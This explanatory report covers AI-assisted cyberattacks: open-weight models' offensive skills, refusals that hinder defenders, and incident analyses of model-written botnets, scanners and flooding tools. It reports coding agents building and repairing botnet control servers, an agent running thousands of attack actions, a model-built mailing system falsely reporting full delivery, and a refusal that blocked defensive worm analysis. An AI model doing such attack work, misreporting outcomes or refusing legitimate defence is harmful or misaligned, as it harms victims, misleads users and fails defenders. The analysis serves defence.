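When Moonshot introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October, it said it had cut the model's offensive abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). This may be harder to undo than a refusal, because removing refusals doesn't automatically restore a missing skill. A user could still try to restore it with further training.

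On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on new simulated networks. Martin reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model solved Zero Energy. These differences are too small to show that either model is better. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42.

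Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it. AISI was testing attack skills, not measuring a general refusal rate, so the model might still refuse other requests. Moonshot's cuts may have weakened the model, but no one appears to have published a comparison with an uncut version. Even with the cuts, it was as capable as one of the most tightly controlled US models of a few months earlier, at least on networks without human defenders.

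Running such a model privately takes far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they would fill 1.5 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most people would have to rent machines or use a hosting company, which could add its own filters but doesn't have to.

#### How long the gap lasts

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in offensive cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap at six to seven months in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits the shorter end of these estimates. It came out four months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights a month later.

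AISI warned in July that the earlier pattern might not continue, because closed models had just made unusually large gains. The December results suggest that the pattern has broadly held so far. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If so, access rules for closed models give defenders several months to find and fix weaknesses. That helps a company that can update its servers quickly, but is much less useful to a factory whose equipment rarely gets updates.

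### Who pays for the restrictions?

Complaints about refusals come mainly from people whose work resembles an attack. AppSec Santa describes asking Claude to help analyse a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that targeted Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. Claude blocked the request and referred the user to the verification programme. Even a two-day review is a long delay for defenders if the worm is already spreading.

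Some evidence suggests that wider access helps them. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. However, OpenAI chose to publish this comment in its announcement. Atkinson also credits better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, so his comment doesn't show how much refusals had hindered the earlier models.

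No study appears to have measured how much refusals and access rules hinder teachers. OpenAI's terms allow educational uses, and a university can apply to Anthropic's programme. But Anthropic doesn't offer verified access on its free plan, and it allows only organisations with Red Team Access to develop attack tools. A lecturer who wants students to write a DNS poisoning program for an isolated classroom network would probably struggle to qualify, since a class is neither a testing firm nor a professional attack team. The lecturer could use an open-weight model instead, but the students would then work without any monitoring.

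AISI mentions other advantages of open weights for legitimate users: private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. Private hosting is especially useful for diagnosing network faults, because a packet capture can contain passwords and customers' messages that an engineer may not be allowed to send to an outside company.

Supporters of restrictions can accept all these drawbacks and still argue that the restrictions are worthwhile. A model that does an expert's work cheaply lets one attacker attempt far more break-ins, and a company that monitors its users may notice and stop some of these attempts. Attackers can switch to an open-weight model, but it will only be as capable as older closed models. This gap matters most for difficult attacks such as Zero Energy, which only closed models had solved by early December 2026.

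In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for a level of access between unrestricted release and limiting the strongest models to a few selected organisations. OpenAI has a commercial interest in having many customers, but there is also a practical case for wider access, because small organisations run vulnerable networks too and few have a professional attack team that could qualify for the highest levels of access.

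Refusals by the newest closed models can do very little to stop someone from getting a simple program that floods a website with requests, because the open-weight DeepSeek R1 could already write one in 2025. Refusals can do more against attacks that require long planning or exploit an unfamiliar weakness, because closed models still have a clear lead there.

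## What have attackers done with model-written network code?

Attackers have used language models to write flooding tools, scanners and control servers for botnets, which are groups of infected devices that an attacker controls together. Most of the evidence comes from careless attackers who left their conversations with a model on an open server or the model's comments in their source code, so investigators know a good deal about how some of these tools were made, but much less about how common they are or how much damage they did.

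Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store users' requests on their computers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of such records from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed the files online.

One of the ten cases Talos describes is about flooding tools, and another features a purpose-built scanner. Talos chose the cases to show a wide range of uses, so they can't be used to estimate how much of attackers' AI use is of this kind. Talos also doesn't give the size of its collection, so the share that concerned network code is unknown.

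### Flooding tools

In the flooding case, an operator who seemed to know little about programming had a model write tools for denial-of-service attacks. The operator apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to refuse further changes as the purpose became clearer, but it had already delivered the basic tools. The operator also complained that bots were not connecting properly, and couldn't fix such problems without the model's help. Talos reports no completed attack, so the case shows that a novice can get flooding tools written, but not how well they worked.

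Much more is known about the code of TuxBot v3 Evolution, a botnet framework for routers, cameras and similar devices. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered its complete source code. The developer had left a model's working notes in the comments, including remarks about what "the user" wanted. About 60 files carried the same warning that the code was only for education and authorised research.

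Unit 42 estimates that about 70% of TuxBot works, including its scanning, password guessing and several kinds of flood. Its attack menu has 78 options, but they lead to only six routines, one of which is an unfinished cryptocurrency miner. Forty-seven of the options lead to the same TCP flood, including every option that is supposed to flood a website with page requests. The program contains code for the website floods but never runs it.

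Over three days in January 2026, the developer's automated tests of TuxBot produced 254 reports on packet rates, throughput and errors. These measurements can easily miss a fault like this one, because the wrong kind of flood also sends many packets.

TuxBot's collection of ready-made exploits doesn't work either, because the program that packages them and the program that loads them use different file formats. Both programs may look correct when read separately, so the fault is easiest to find by running them together. Unit 42 blames most of the defects on model-written code that nobody reviewed. But it traces one, a mismatched encryption key, to the developer changing one part of the program without updating another, which is a mistake people made long before language models existed.

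It is also unclear how much of the working flood code a model wrote. At least 50 of the roughly 92 attack methods in TuxBot's source code come from earlier botnet families. The comments prove that a model helped write the framework, but not that it wrote the six routines the program uses.

The 70% figure applies only to the version Unit 42 recovered. Its researchers repaired several features with a few requests to a language model, and the developer could have done the same. Six new samples appeared in April 2026, and the live control server identifies itself differently from the recovered code, which suggests the operator has a different and perhaps more complete version.

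### Scanners and network maps

In Talos's report, a French-speaking operator used a model to turn public research about React2Shell, a web server flaw, into a fast scanner that searched the internet for vulnerable servers and a second program that collected passwords and source code from them. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the files Talos recovered contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

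That rate is weak evidence of the code's quality, because nobody knows how many of the 9,180 machines had the flaw. It does show why imperfect code can still be profitable. Talos found wrong labels, unreliable checks and features that didn't work as described, but a scanner with a long list of targets can miss many vulnerable servers and still find enough.

Talos recovered no conversation in this case. It inferred the model's role from instruction files that the operator had written for an agent, and from the resulting tools and logs. In another case, Talos found model conversations and software for mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but nothing in the conversations connected the model to the mining software. An agent's logs beside an attack tool are not enough to show that the agent wrote the tool.

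In a third case, an agent had mixed results. Over two long sessions, it carried out more than 4,200 actions against live-camera and AI services for a Chinese-speaking operator. It reached camera recordings, some almost a day long, without an account and wrote a program to play them. It then adapted an exploit for a reported flaw in the server software. The server repeatedly appeared to crash, but the agent never gained control of it.

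Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes a script for mapping a company's internal network. On 3 June 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to enter a Windows server and ran the script within minutes. The script listed the company's users, computers and groups, then produced a neatly formatted report. About half an hour later, the attacker brought in a tool for copying data out of the network.

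Huntress considers the script "undeniably" AI-generated. Its title called it "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", as if the attacker had repeatedly pasted errors into a chat. It tried five ways of finding the same server and still contained a placeholder for a server name the attacker should have entered. Huntress is probably right, but people also copy templates without filling them in, and there is no record of a model producing this script. The script is also little evidence of traffic-crafting skill, because it got its information through standard Windows functions and didn't build packets.

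### Running a botnet

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* provides stronger evidence. TrendAI, a security company's research group, obtained 200 logs of sessions in which a Russian-speaking attacker used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The attacker controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and had access to its database. When the old control system became unreliable, the agent wrote a new server, installed it and fixed its errors. The attacker only described the desired result in ordinary Russian.

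The six minutes in the title are the time it took to get the new server running. The clinic's computers did not all reconnect until two hours and 40 minutes after the work began, partly because the attacker took a break and partly because the old server was still receiving some of the traffic. The agent worked out the second cause and told the attacker to shut the old server down.

TrendAI also says the attacker did just 11% of the work. That figure is the attacker's share of the text in the logs, which is a poor measure of work because a model produces a lot of text whenever it writes a program or explains an error. TrendAI says the model wrote twelve times as many words as the attacker, but a split of 89% to 11% is a ratio of only about eight to one.

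The network code was simple. The infected computers fetched their commands through ordinary web requests, so their operating systems built the packets. TrendAI estimates that an experienced developer could have written the code within a day. The agent mainly saved time and dealt with faults as they appeared. It refused to write a program that would spread through a network by itself.

A model can also help run a botnet whose code it didn't write. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published on 25 August 2026, describes a botnet of Linux devices whose controller sends status information to the language model GLM-5.2. The controller turns some of the model's answers into proposed actions and queues them for a human operator, who must approve any important action. A few minor actions, such as writing to a log, can run automatically. The ordinary bots, which scan and attack other machines, do not run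 this automated review.

Joe Security discovered this by analysing the malware, and that analysis shows what the program can do but not how often anyone has used it. The finding isn't evidence that a model wrote the scanning or flooding code, because a person can easily write a program that queries a model for advice.

Two similar botnets were reported in September 2026. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that has flooding functions and uses xAI's model Grok to help it stay on infected computers. Grok chooses from preset actions, so it doesn't need to write network code for this. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet that is built around an AI agent and spreads through exposed servers running Docker, a system for packaging software.

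### Twelve samples out of 405

These cases were interesting enough to publish, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Unit 42 tried to find out in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by collecting 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and searching for them in records from customers' computers that ran Palo Alto Networks' security software. It found 12 of them, or 3%.

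| Malware | Samples | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Researchers think a model wrote part of it |
| Fake recipe application | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 links its delivery to AI-written code |
| Rhadamanthys password stealer | 1 | Arrived through an AI-assisted attack |
| Fake component of a security product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed bait |

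Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec samples, but its list contains eight, the number needed for the collection's total of 12. None of the 12 is a flooding tool. At least two were included because of how attackers presented or delivered them, with no evidence that a model wrote them.

The count does show that public collections exaggerate the use of AI-written malware. Much of what Unit 42 collected was research code, material that companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. Many of the research programs could attack only the computer they ran on or a private network.

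But nobody tried to use many of the other 97% against a real target, so those samples can't be counted as failed attacks. The percentage also depends heavily on how many demonstrations the collection includes. If 300 of the 405 samples were demonstrations and tests, leaving them out would raise the rate from 3% to 11% (12 out of 105).

Two kinds of missing programs distort the figure by an amount that is hard to measure. Broken programs that never leave the computers they were written on don't enter the collection, and including them would lower the rate. The collection also lacks successful programs that nobody recognises as AI-written, which could raise it. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that a substantial share of the AI-assisted samples it reviewed had file names beginning with "DeepSeek". Careful attackers are less likely to leave such an obvious clue, so recognised samples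 probably come disproportionately from careless ones.

Unit 42's records also end in June 2025, more than a year before it published the count, so they can't include TuxBot's appearance in 2026 or the attacks in the Gemini and Huntress cases. The records come from computers with security software installed, but flooding botnets often consist of cameras, routers and televisions, which seldom have such software. A model-written botnet could infect thousands of these devices without appearing in the count.

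Counting samples doesn't measure harm either. The fake recipe application was one of the 12, but it was found in more than 50 organisations, where Palo Alto Networks' software blocked it. Unit 42 says separately that AI-assisted incidents are still a very small percentage of the threats it tracks. This is probably true of the incidents it can recognise, but an investigator who sees only the traffic or the finished program often can't tell whether a model helped.

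### Who gains?

Talos concludes that skilled attackers gain the most from language models. In the cases it describes, novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked but had trouble improving them. Skilled attackers used models to build much more effective systems, some of which ran attacks from beginning to end without human help.

Knowledge of a protocol can help an attacker catch a model's mistakes even without programming skill. In one Talos case, an operator who knew bulk e-mail well but showed little interest in code had a model build a large mailing system. The system's digital signatures, which mail providers use to verify a sender, were broken throughout the period covered by the logs, and Gmail began limiting its messages. When the system reported that it had delivered all 2,050 messages it sent, the operator found this implausible and told the model to investigate.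 Someone without experience of e-mail might well have believed the report.

TrendAI argues that a non-technical criminal could now run a botnet by reusing the short text files that guided the agent. Its case supports this less than it might seem to, because the attacker had a working botnet before asking the agent to move it. Unit 42 links TuxBot's servers to Keksec, a group known for running several botnets at once. In both cases, a model may have saved time for people who already ran botnets.

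None of these cases shows how much difference the model made. Everyone in Talos's logs used one, so there is no comparison with similar people who worked without it. Skilled attackers would do better than novices with or without a model, and they may also make fewer of the mistakes that expose their logs. A controlled study would give people at several skill levels the same task on an isolated network, let a randomly chosen half at each level use a model, and measure the effect on the target. The range of skill matters because a model could help novices finish an easy task while making little difference to experts, but help mainly the experts on a hard one.

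### Have denial-of-service attacks changed?

The size of the largest known floods is weak evidence about the role of language models. In March 2026, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that US, German and Canadian authorities had disrupted four botnets that sold denial-of-service attacks. Together, the botnets had infected more than three million devices and carried out over 315,000 attack commands. One of them, Aisuru, had reached a peak of 31.4 terabits per second in December 2025.

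The strength of a flood depends mainly on the number of devices and the speed of their connections. If each device sends 10 megabits per second, 2,000 televisions produce 20 gigabits per second, and three million devices produce 30 terabits per second, 1,500 times as much. Better code can use somewhat more of each connection, but it can't make up for a difference that large.

A model could have a greater effect on how many devices an attacker infects, for example by helping them write scanners faster. But a growing botnet isn't evidence of AI use. A government security notice, *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, describes a botnet of about 200,000 devices that spreads by trying passwords and exploiting known flaws, methods that botnets used long before models could write code.

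Researchers can't isolate the effect of models from these figures alone. A rise in the number of attacks could also come from cheaper attack services, more insecure devices or better reporting, and a fall could follow a police operation. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which tools a model had helped write and compare their use with that of similar tools written by people. A change in the kind of attack might be easier to notice, for example if floods began to exploit new protocol weaknesses soon after their publication, but researchers would still have to show that models were the reason.

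### What authorship changes for defenders

Model-written code is a particular problem for signature matching, in which security software compares a file with known malicious files or pieces of text. The script in the Huntress case was probably unique, so a list of known files would not have included it. When Arctic Wolf collected its AI-assisted samples, signature-based antivirus products failed to detect 39% of them. Such products also miss new malware written by people, so measuring how much of the problem comes from AI would require comparing that figure with the miss rate for equally new human-written malware.

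Behavioural detection looks for suspicious activity, whatever the program looks like. The clinic's computers contacted their control server every few seconds, and TrendAI recommends watching for such regular outgoing contact. Unit 42 reports that all 12 samples it found on customers' computers set off alerts and that none required a new method of detection. This result doesn't show that existing software catches everything, because Palo Alto Networks sells the software that raised the alerts and the count leaves out any AI-written malware that nobody recognised.

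Defenders can also watch for traffic to unused internal addresses. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* suggests sending that traffic to one place, where any scan would be a reason to investigate. This should catch a program that tries one address after another, but would be less likely to catch a script like the one Huntress found, which could get a list of computers from the company's directory.

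Other defences act directly on the traffic, so they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the attack program. An internet provider can discard outgoing packets whose source address doesn't belong to the customer sending them. This prevents many amplification attacks, because they rely on requests that carry the victim's address as the sender. It doesn't stop a botnet whose devices use their own addresses, against which a website needs spare capacity, request limits and filtering. Limits on each address work less well when thousands of devices each send only a little traffic.

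Researchers are also developing ways to recognise attacks run by agents. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoy services to identify the model behind an attack.

Andy Piazza of Unit 42 thinks that AI-assisted attacks don't yet require organisations to redesign their defences. Speed may be the most important change. After the authorities shut down a large botnet, similar ones have usually returned within weeks, according to Tech Jack Solutions, whereas the clinic attacker's agent restored control in less than three hours. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attacker had only eight computers to reconnect and nobody had seized the old server. But if agents make it this easy to rebuild a control server, removing one will disrupt attacks for less time. TrendAI therefore advises defenders to also block the attacker's connections and keep watching for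 infected computers that try to reconnect.
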